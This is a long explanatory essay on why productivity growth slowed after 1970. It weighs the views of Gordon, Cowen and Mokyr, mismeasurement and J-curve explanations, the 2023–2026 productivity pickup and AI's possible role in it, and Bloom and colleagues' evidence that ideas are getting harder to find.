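Productivity growth slowed in other rich countries too, but from a higher rate. GDP per hour in Western Europe grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, roughly twice the American rate, and Japan's grew even faster. Much of that growth came from post-war rebuilding and catching up with American technology, so the later slowdown there is weaker evidence than the American one that invention slowed.

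Europe also missed the 1990s burst in productivity growth. In *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), Bart van Ark and two colleagues found that annual growth in US GDP per hour rose from 1.2% in 1973–95 to 2.3% in 1995–2006, while in the 15 countries in the European Union before 2004 it fell from 2.4% to 1.5%. European firms could buy the same computers, so the difference must have come from something else, such as how firms organised work or how easily they could expand.

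### Gordon's one-time gains

Gordon attributes the fast growth of 1920–70 to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and sewers, and modern chemicals and medicines. They changed nearly every part of daily life. By one estimate Gordon cites, a typical housewife in North Carolina in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying about 35 tons of water. Pipes ended that work, a gain that could happen only once. The same is true of lighting dark homes, ridding cities of horse manure, and speeding up travel from a horse's pace to a jet's.

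He considers the computer revolution narrow by comparison. It transformed entertainment, communication and information, but people's food, clothes, houses and cars changed far less after 1970 than in the half-century before. He thinks the 1990s burst in productivity growth ended because it was another one-time gain. Offices replaced typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers, shops installed barcode scanners, and most had finished by about 2005.

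Gordon illustrates his point with a choice. You can keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or you can have everything invented since then but must carry your water in and your waste out. Almost everyone chooses the first option. This shows that sanitation is valuable, but not that progress was faster when it arrived. Most people would also give up electricity before agriculture, yet growth was far slower when people invented farming.

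Every invention is a one-time gain, and growth continues because others follow. The one-time argument therefore implies a slowdown in productivity growth only if the next inventions are smaller, and we can't learn that from the history of plumbing. Gordon's evidence that they are smaller is the record since 1970 and his judgement that the technologies he could see coming in the 2010s, including robots, driverless cars and AI, would spread slowly.

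Gordon expected US output per hour to grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. That forecast has 14 years left to run, but output per hour in US businesses has grown by 2.2% a year since 2019. Gordon's figure covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity grows more slowly, but that explains only part of the difference.

### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar case earlier, in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that Americans had for centuries benefited from "low-hanging fruit": free land, major technological breakthroughs, and bright children who had lacked the chance of an education. He thought they had used up most of it by the 1970s. Only one of these three sources of growth is technology. Education is another, but a country can raise the share of its young people who finish secondary school from under a tenth to most of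 them only once, and then it has to find growth elsewhere.

Much of Cowen's evidence is that median family income has grown more slowly since 1973. This is a poor guide to technology, because median income also grows more slowly when the rich take a larger share of income or when families get smaller. His better argument is that national accounts value much of the output of government, health care and education at what it costs, so spending that achieves little still counts as growth. As these sectors expand, the true slowdown could be worse than the official one. Unlike Gordon, Cowen expected the stagnation to end, and he promised in his book's subtitle that America "will (eventually) feel better".

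In *Is the Rate of Scientific Progress Slowing Down?* (2019), Cowen and Ben Southwood looked at a wider range of measures: productivity, TFP, GDP growth, patents, crop yields, life expectancy, Moore's law and progress per researcher. They concluded that there was wide-ranging evidence of a slowdown. However, the first three measures overlap, since they all come from the national accounts and nearly always move together. Life expectancy also depends heavily on diet, smoking and drugs, and progress per researcher can fall while total progress holds steady, if there are enough new researchers.

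### Mokyr's reply

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks Gordon and Cowen can't predict future technology from the past, just as people in 1870 could not have predicted the next century by extrapolating from steam engines. In *Secular Stagnation? Not in Your Life* (2014), he argues that it is better to ask whether the conditions for invention have improved, and that they clearly have.

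His main reason is that science and tools improve each other. The telescope and the microscope opened up new fields in the seventeenth century, and X-ray methods later revealed the structure of DNA. Scientists now have gene sequencing, powerful computers and instant access to each other's findings. The easy discoveries may already have been made, but better tools keep making harder ones possible.

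Mokyr's argument about better scientific tools is a good answer to anyone who treats the slowdown as permanent, but it gives no reason to expect any particular rate of growth. Better tools raise productivity growth only if they improve faster than new discoveries become harder to make. Scientists already had most of the tools he cites in 2014, and productivity growth stayed low for the rest of that decade. He also argues that GDP is increasingly the wrong measure, because statisticians designed it for an economy of wheat and steel. If driverless cars freed up half of commuters' travelling time, for instance, GDP would capture little of the benefit.

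### Did statisticians miss the growth?

People who think GDP misses some growth most often point to free digital services. The economist Chad Syverson tested the idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If productivity after 2004 had kept growing as fast as in the decade before, US output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. By far the largest estimate he found of the value of Internet technologies to consumers was less than a third of that. The slowdown also occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that made or used more digital technology.

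Later experiments produced much larger values. For *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked thousands of Americans how much money they would need to go without various services for a year. The median was $17,530 for search engines and $8,414 for email. Multiplying the search engine figure by 250 million adults gives more than $4 trillion, which would fill Syverson's gap on its own.

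But GDP measures what people pay, and most things are worth more than people pay for them. Asking the same question about tap water, antibiotics or electric light would also produce enormous sums. Anyone who adds the uncounted value of search engines to growth since 2004 should also add that of Gordon's great inventions to growth in 1920–70, which could make the slowdown larger.

Studies of specific errors in measuring growth suggest that these errors have grown little, so they can't explain much of the slowdown. When a new product replaces an old one, statisticians often assume that its quality-adjusted price changed in line with those of surviving products. Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimate in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019) that this assumption hides about half a percentage point of US growth a year, and only slightly more after 2005 than before. David Byrne, John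 Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) found that correcting computer prices makes the slowdown slightly larger, because the United States manufactured more computers in the 1990s than it did later. McKinsey consultants quoted by IP Carrier (2026) estimate that mismeasurement might explain at most 10% of the slowdown.

### Slow returns and the productivity J-curve

Another possibility is that the growth is real but late. Electric power stations opened in New York and London in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from long rotating shafts, so owners packed the machines tightly around them, often on several floors. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved little.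 The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out single-storey factories in the order of the work. That meant waiting for old buildings to wear out and for a generation of engineers to learn new methods, so factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson add that productivity statistics can mislead while firms adapt to a new technology. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it moves ten of them from production to redesigning the work around the technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. Once the redesign is finished, all 100 return to production and make 110 units a day. Measured productivity jumps by 22%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than at the start.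 Statisticians first overlook the investment and then mistake its returns for a sudden gain in efficiency. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting such hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP in 2017 by 15.9%. TFP would have been nearly 80% higher in 2017 if it had kept growing at its 1920–70 rate after 1970, so the J-curve for computers can explain about a fifth of the shortfall.

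For AI, the same theory predicts that early productivity figures will look too low. Federal Reserve (2026) officials compare AI with electrification and expect that firms will have to retrain workers and reorganise before they get the full benefit. Some firms that tried AI have already given it up. A delayed gain is plausible, but weak growth now is consistent both with a large gain still to come and with no gain at all. Economists could test the theory if they could measure the hidden investment directly, for example through the hours employees spend reorganising their work.

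### Causes other than technology

The productivity slowdown of the 1970s coincided with a jump in the price of oil. In *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* (2004), Nordhaus found that the slowdown was concentrated in the industries that depended most on energy, such as pipelines and electric utilities. But oil became cheap again in 1986, and productivity growth didn't recover for another ten years, so oil explains the start of the slowdown better than its length.

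The end of the highway-building boom may also have contributed to the slowdown. The United States built most of its interstate highways between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, and Fernald showed in *Roads to Prosperity?* (1999) that the industries with the most vehicles gained the most productivity from them. A second network would not have brought the same gain. This makes it a one-time gain of the kind Gordon describes, though it came from public construction and needed no new invention.

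Spending has also shifted from goods to services, where productivity usually grows more slowly. Vollrath attributes about 0.2 percentage points of the fall in the growth rate of US income per person to this shift. Technology partly caused the shift by making factories more efficient, which left a growing share of the economy in work such as nursing and teaching.

### A slowdown, or steady steps?

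Philippon disputes the premise that productivity should grow by a constant percentage. He and his colleagues fitted a straight line to US total factor productivity, which rises along that line by 2.5% of its 1947 level each year. That fixed increase equals growth of about 1.6% in 1970 but just over 0.8% in 2026.

On this view, growth slows only when the amount added each year shrinks. To keep growing at 2.5%, its rate in 1947, the US economy would now have to add three times as much each year as it did then, and few people would call failing to do so stagnation. But percentages are still the right measure for working out when living standards will next double.

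Steady steps don't explain everything in Gordon's record, however.

| Period | TFP growth in Gordon's figures | TFP growth with constant steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The two columns use different data, and Gordon's TFP rises more slowly overall, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. Constant steps imply a gentle decline in the growth rate, without the sharp drop after 1970, the recovery in the 1990s or the second drop after 2004.

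They do not make Gordon's inventions irrelevant either. Philippon finds that the size of the yearly step in TFP changed around 1930, when electricity and the engine were transforming American industry. Perhaps a major general-purpose technology raises the step, and TFP then keeps rising in a straight line. The computer has not raised the step, at least not for long. The test for AI is whether TFP begins to rise by clearly more than 0.025 a year. At today's level, doubling the step would mean TFP growth of about 1.7% a year.

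### The pickup since 2023

US productivity growth has recently looked much stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the economy, grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. The bureau's preliminary figure for the same quarter of 2026 was 3.6%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

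An annualised rate is the growth that would result if a quarter's pace continued for a whole year. An annualised rate of 3.6% means output per hour rose by about 0.9% in the quarter. An error of 0.25% in the quarter's output or hours therefore shifts the annualised rate by a percentage point. Statisticians revise both the output and hours figures as better data arrive.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
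| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | – |

Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* and Quartz (2026) report the revisions for the fourth and first quarters. The revisions go in both directions, and the largest is one percentage point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the figure for the third quarter of 2025 because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated, while the cut for early 2026 came mainly from lower output.

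Productivity growth looks steadier when each quarter is compared with the same quarter a year earlier. By that measure, growth was 1.9% for the 2025 quarter first reported at 4.9%. For the 2026 quarter reported at 3.6%, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives year-over-year growth of 2.1%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. This is a clear improvement, but it only matches the average since 1947 and is well below the pace of the late 1990s.

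The apparent size of the improvement depends on the starting date. Annual productivity growth was 2.1% in 2021, −1.5% in 2022, 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. It averaged 2.4% over the last three years but 1.5% over all five, the same as before the pandemic. The average since 2019 is higher because measured productivity jumped in 2020, when lockdowns eliminated many low-paid service jobs and left the more productive ones.

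Productivity growth has turned around in Britain too. Using tax records, Pittaway and Hunsaker (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, find that output per hour grew by 1.1% a year in the two years to mid-2026, after falling by 0.7% a year in the two years before. It grew by 0.7% a year in the late 2010s. The official labour survey shows no such recovery, but Pittaway and Hunsaker consider it less reliable. Here again, part of the recent growth only makes up for the earlier fall.

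### How much of it is AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a November 2026 review, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far. They think the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, but they expect AI's effects on productivity to be large and lasting. They completed most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

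By the second quarter of 2026, people were using generative AI in 6.3% of US work hours. If it made them 25% more productive in those hours, and they spent all the time they saved on extra work, total output per hour would be about 1.6% higher than without AI. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, this is less than half a percentage point a year. Business productivity has grown one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than it did in 2005–2022, so even on these generous assumptions, AI tools would explain less than half of the pickup. They would explain even less of the strong growth in 2024, when people used them in only 4.1% of work hours.

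One of the older factors may be how firms hired during the pandemic. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, argues that firms kept more workers in 2020 and 2021 than they needed. When demand recovered, they could produce more without hiring. That raises output per hour for a few years, but the gains stop once firms have no spare workers left.

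If AI were responsible, productivity should have risen most in the industries that use it most. Çakır Melek and Miller checked this for the Kansas City Fed in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026), using data up to mid-2025. Productivity tended to grow about two percentage points a year faster for each additional 10% of an industry's firms that used AI.

That relationship is too strong to be the effect of AI alone. If the extra 10% of firms produced the whole gain, their productivity would have to grow about 20 percentage points a year faster than other firms'. More likely, industries that were already growing quickly also adopted AI early. Çakır Melek and Miller warn that causation can run both ways.

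Çakır Melek and Miller also measured how much each industry contributed to the national pickup, taking its size into account. Differences in AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in these contributions. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, which includes software and online services, even though manufacturers use less AI. A small group of industries produced most of the gains. The industries that contributed least, which together make up 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance.

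The best evidence for an effect of AI comes from the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than productivity in the rest of the economy. Programming is one of the things AI does best, so one would expect its effect to appear in this sector first. But information was already among the leading contributors to US productivity growth in the 2010s.

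### Working harder or working better?

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, or because firms use their existing equipment more intensively. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (TFP) series tries to remove both effects. It corrects for utilisation, or how intensively firms use their workers and machines, so that a boom doesn't look like an advance in technology. The table shows the series' annualised growth rates.

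| | Third quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output per hour | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| TFP | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% |
| Utilisation | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% |

Over the four quarters, output per hour grew by about 2.0%. Fuller use of capacity contributed 1.5 points, and more capital and skill per hour contributed 0.9. Adjusted TFP, the part most closely tied to technology, fell by 0.4%.

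The fall of more than 2% a year in the adjusted US series in early 2026 mostly reflects noise. Economists can't observe utilisation directly, so they infer it, largely from changes in the length of the working week. Still, the series doesn't support the idea that AI had raised the economy's underlying efficiency by mid-2026.

Companies' spending on data centres and chips for AI can also raise output per hour without raising TFP, because it increases the capital used per hour worked. Output per hour keeps rising this way only as long as capital grows faster than hours.

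The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and estimates the probability that it is now in a high-growth period. With data up to the end of 2025, that probability was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on adjusted TFP. TFP has fallen for two quarters since then, which would presumably lower the second figure.

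### Why a few quarters can't settle it

The same model shows how hard the 1990s boom was to recognise at the time. With the data available today, it clearly identifies high growth in the mid-1990s. When the San Francisco Fed's economists ran it on data only up to 1997, the result was uncertain, and labour productivity gave a stronger signal than TFP, as it does now. Even this test overstates what forecasters could have known in 1997, because they had only unrevised figures. The parallel is encouraging for optimists, but it is a single case, chosen because a boom followed.

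Productivity figures for single quarters have misled people recently. Moeller's *U.S. Productivity Strength Revised Up in Q3* reported at the time that productivity grew at an annualised 5.2% in the third quarter of 2023, but growth for the whole year was 2.0%.

A rough calculation suggests that a year of data is too little to tell productivity growth of 1.5% from growth of 2.5%. The latest five quarterly growth rates have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical distance from the average, of about 1.9 percentage points. If quarters vary independently by that much, the average of four has a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. Averaging the 14 quarters from the start of 2023 to mid-2026 shrinks the margin to about one point, which is only just enough to tell the two rates apart, and not enough after allowing for revisions, the business cycle and the choice of a starting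 date right after a bad year.

John Williams, president of the New York Fed, called it "extraordinarily difficult" to identify changes in productivity growth as they happen, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026). At first, he said, a permanent rise looks much like a temporary one.

AI might raise productivity permanently without permanently raising its growth rate. *Federal Reserve economists aren’t sold that AI will actually make workers more* (Lichtenberg, 2025), which compares AI with the light bulb, covers a paper by Federal Reserve economists that raises this possibility. Suppose AI makes the whole economy 10% more productive and takes ten years to spread. Productivity growth would be about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then return to its old rate, while productivity itself would stay higher. Even perfect measurements in the middle of that decade wouldn't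 show whether the faster growth would last. The burst of growth that began in 1996 lasted nine years before growth fell by more than half.

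## Are ideas getting harder to find?

The United States spends far more on research than it did in the mid-twentieth century, yet total factor productivity (TFP) grows more slowly. If each researcher now contributes less, technology can keep improving at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known attempt to measure this. The *American Economic Review* published their paper in 2020. They split growth into two parts:

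growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If an economy grows by 2% a year with 1,000 researchers, and later needs 4,000 to grow at the same rate, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

### What is an effective researcher?

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing spending on research by the average income of men with a university degree. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, not the number of researchers actually employed. In an example from the economist Matt Clancy's review of the debate (Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*), an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000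 effective researchers in both years, even if it spends half of the money on equipment.

Dividing research spending by wages matters because wages rise as the economy grows. Spending adjusted only for inflation would go up even if the same people did the same work for higher pay. Dividing by wages also partly adjusts for talent, since a lab that has to hire less able people can usually pay them less.

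### Moore's law with 18 times the researchers

Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971. That is 41% a year with annual compounding, or 35% as a continuous rate, the figure Bloom and colleagues use. They added up research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers and found that the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

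If the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or by 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and the number of transistors would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26, depending on how they adjust for research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung that has nothing to do with transistors. Counting only Intel's research would give a factor of 347, but Intel was a start-up with 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

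They also assume that the growth rate held steady to 2014. If Moore's law had already begun to slow, research productivity fell even further.

### Crops, medicine and companies

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise wherever they could find data on both research and results.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years for research productivity to halve |
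| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
| Wheat yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 21 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (rose 1.7-fold) | – |
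| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |
| All cancers, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 116 |
| Sales of listed companies | Three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 6 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |

Research productivity nearly always falls, but the size of the fall varies a lot, even within one crop. For corn, the fall is much larger if you count only research on seeds than if you also count research on pesticides and herbicides.

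For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials on a disease, and results by years of life saved. In 1985, for each published cancer trial, there were more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, there was just over one. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so some fields may get easier before they get harder. Articles are also a questionable measure of effort, because scientists under pressure to publish can produce more of them without doing more research.

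For companies, the measures of success were sales, stock market value, number of employees and sales per employee. Measured by sales, research productivity rose in only 12% to 22% of firms, depending on how many decades of data each firm had. These results are the hardest to interpret because firms can gain sales for reasons unrelated to research. Young firms also usually grow faster than mature ones, so following the same firms for decades would tend to show a decline even if ideas were no harder to find. Clancy reports that other economists found similar declines among firms in China and Germany.

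### What the factor of 41 measures

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues compared TFP growth with spending on research, software and creative works such as books and films. From the 1930s to the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 23, while TFP growth slowed by a factor of about 1.8. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from adding researchers without getting faster growth, and only a small part from slower TFP growth.

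Research productivity fell by about 5% a year on average, which halves it every 13 years. That rate doesn't depend on starting in the 1930s, a decade of unusually fast TFP growth in Gordon's figures. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, research productivity fell 8-fold, which also means it halved about every 13 years. From the 1980s to the 2000s it fell only 1.7-fold, a halving time of about 26 years, because TFP growth recovered in the 1990s.

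Bloom and colleagues studied individual fields as well as the whole economy, and found that research on chips, corn and heart disease rose steeply in each field. This answers an objection drawn from the work of several economists in the late 1990s, who argued that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, so that the number working on each one stays the same. The total number of researchers would then rise without any single product becoming harder to improve.

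The opposite objection is that ideas do get harder to find within each field, but new fields replace old ones. Clancy cites Guzey and Rischel (2021), who argue that progress consists mostly of new kinds of technology, such as the car, rather than improvements to old ones, such as faster horses. But TFP should include gains from new fields, and TFP growth per researcher also fell. Years of life saved also include gains from both old and new kinds of treatment.

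Neither answer rules out the possibility that all the extra researchers went into improving existing products while a small, constant number kept discovering new fields as easily as ever. Bloom and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they see no reason why the number of people doing such productive research would stay fixed as the population grew.

### The equation behind the claim

The paper tests the economist Paul Romer's 1990 assumption that technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Under this assumption, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially forever. Romer made the assumption, in work that later won him a Nobel prize, partly because it was mathematically convenient.

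In 1995 Charles Jones, later one of the paper's co-authors, pointed out that the assumption doesn't fit the twentieth century. The number of scientists and engineers in American research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, according to figures quoted in *Draft for comment*, an essay by the writer Jason Crawford. In Romer's model, growth of 2% a year should have become growth of 10%. His alternative, the idea production function, is the equation that Kremer used for the very long run, with researchers in place of the whole population. In the notation of Bloom and colleagues, it is

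growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. (Kremer's ψ is λ here, and his φ is 1 − β.)

The exponent λ allows for duplication, as when two laboratories race to make the same discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. If λ is 0.75, the same doubling raises the flow by only 68%.

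The exponent β describes how much harder a given percentage improvement becomes as technology advances. If β is 0, improvement gets no harder, as in Romer's model. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that the same number of researchers can produce. If β is 3, the same doubling cuts that growth to an eighth.

For growth to stay constant, the extra researchers must exactly offset the extra difficulty. *S*^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of *S*, while *A*^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of *A*. The two cancel when

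growth rate of *A* = λ × growth rate of *S* / β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and technology starts out growing at 1.5% a year. The table compares an economy where the number of researchers grows by 4.5% a year with one where it never changes.

| | Start | After 46 years | After 92 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Growing research** | | | |
| Researchers | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Research productivity | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
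| Level of technology | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Growth rate | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| **Constant research** | | | |
| Researchers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Research productivity | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Level of technology | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Growth rate | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Ideas get harder to find in both economies, but research productivity falls much further in the one that keeps growing. A collapse in research productivity is therefore compatible with steady exponential growth, and can even result from it, because the growing economy has used up more of the easier ideas.

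The same reasoning explains why research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips improved far faster than almost anything else. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves. This gives about 7 / 35, or 0.2, for chips and 3.4 for the economy. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip made the next 1% improvement only about 15% harder, whereas each doubling of TFP would make it more than ten times harder. Research productivity fell faster for chips because they went through many more doublings. Chips were so useful that it was worth hiring ever more people to improve them.

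Allowing for duplicated research changes the result only modestly. With λ, the duplication parameter, at 0.75, research productivity in the US economy falls by 4.1% a year and halves in 17 years instead of 13. We can't tell from steady growth whether the cause is duplication or ideas getting harder to find, which β measures, because a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.25 gives the same long-run growth as a λ of 1 with a β of 3.

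The model implies slower technological growth in the long run, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people go into research, or while countries such as China bring in people who previously had no chance to do it. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a research workforce that grew by 1% a year would eventually produce technological growth of only 0.33% a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may already have contributed to the slowdown in productivity since about 2000. For technological growth to keep accelerating, the number of researchers would have to grow at an ever higher rate, or each researcher would have to become more productive.

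### Why would it get harder?

The simplest explanation is that people find the easiest ideas first. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as a random search in which a new technique matters only if it beats the best one so far. If every attempt is equally likely to turn out well, the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best yet, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Attempts become less likely to succeed even though nobody has become worse at research. Drug developers call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new drug has to improve on all the good ones doctors can already prescribe.

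The economist Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. They can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, but narrow specialists have to work in teams to solve problems that one person could once have solved alone. As this theory predicts, Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams.

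Longer training can account for only a little of the decline. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career, far less than the 41-fold fall. Most of the burden would have to come from specialisation. If a project that once took one inventor now takes a team of four, output per person falls to a quarter. People who know only one field may also miss ideas that combine several.

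Institutions may also be part of the explanation. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing more research to protect their market position instead of to create something new, and that publicly funded research in the United States has shrunk as a share of GDP. Clancy's review adds that companies have retreated from basic science, that the scientific workforce is ageing, and that universities reward scientists for collecting citations. These causes would be easier to reverse than a shortage of good ideas.

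They might also explain the timing better. Crawford points out that if rising difficulty were the only factor, growth would have been fastest in prehistory, when the easiest ideas were still available. Instead it accelerated for thousands of years, because people's ability to find ideas grew faster than the difficulty of finding them. Explaining the slowdown after 1970 therefore requires a change around then, either in how quickly ideas got harder to find or in how quickly people got better at finding them.

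### Why expect constant percentages?

The economist Brad DeLong, who built one of the long-run series on world output, raises the most basic objection. He accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by the paper's definition, but asks why that definition should be the benchmark (DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*). He is also not surprised that an innovation does less for people's well-being when they are already much richer.

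Clancy uses corn to illustrate the disagreement. If the same amount of research adds 1.5 bushels per acre every year, yields grow by 1.5% a year at 100 bushels per acre and by 1% at 150. By the paper's measure, research productivity has fallen by a third, but a farmer might say that researchers are doing as well as before.

Crawford makes a similar point with the example of a company whose five salespeople each sell $1 million a year. The next year it has ten salespeople, who also sell $1 million each, so sales double, as they did the year before. If "sales productivity" meant the growth rate of sales divided by the number of salespeople, it would have halved. The head of sales would rightly call that definition nonsense, because each salesperson sold as much as before.

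Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about words, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Crawford defends the definition as a test of a specific theory. Romer's model and many later ones assumed that a constant number of researchers could produce constant percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues show that this assumption is wrong. This matters for policy because in those models, a permanent increase in research funding permanently raises the growth rate. In Jones's model, it raises the growth rate only temporarily, although it leaves people permanently richer.

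The choice of measure matters more in some fields than in others, and for chips it reverses the result. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so did the number added each year. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each one was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

But in most of the other cases, research productivity still falls when progress is measured in absolute steps, though by less. TFP growing at about 1.5% a year roughly triples between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a one-percent gain at the end is three times as large in absolute terms as one at the start. This reduces the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about 14-fold. If Philippon is right that TFP rises by constant steps, those steps still took more and more researchers. Corn yields no more than doubled, so the 12-fold fall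 for corn becomes at least 6-fold.

Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved and number of new drugs rather than in percentages, because life expectancy has long risen by a fairly constant number of years per decade. These measures also fell relative to research effort. DeLong's objection is a good reason not to take the factor of 41 literally, but it doesn't remove the decline.

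### Are there really 23 times as many researchers?

Research productivity can also appear to fall because a simple count of researchers ignores differences in ability. As research expands, it may draw in people with less talent for it. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) use earnings data to estimate that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. They attribute a large part of the measured decline in research productivity to this change. The effect would be temporary, lasting only while research takes up a growing share of the workforce.

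Bloom and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They say their method already gives less weight to less able researchers because laboratories pay them less, though this works only if pay reflects talent for research. They estimate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by average graduate pay. If the average graduate became less able as more people went to university, that would hold down average pay and make the number look too high. They therefore repeated their calculations using GDP per person instead of graduate pay, and got similar results.

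The name "researchers" is also misleading, because the measure includes so much equipment. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that laboratories' use of inputs other than labour has grown much faster than their workforce. It attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to those inputs, which implies that progress has depended more on buying better equipment than on hiring more people.

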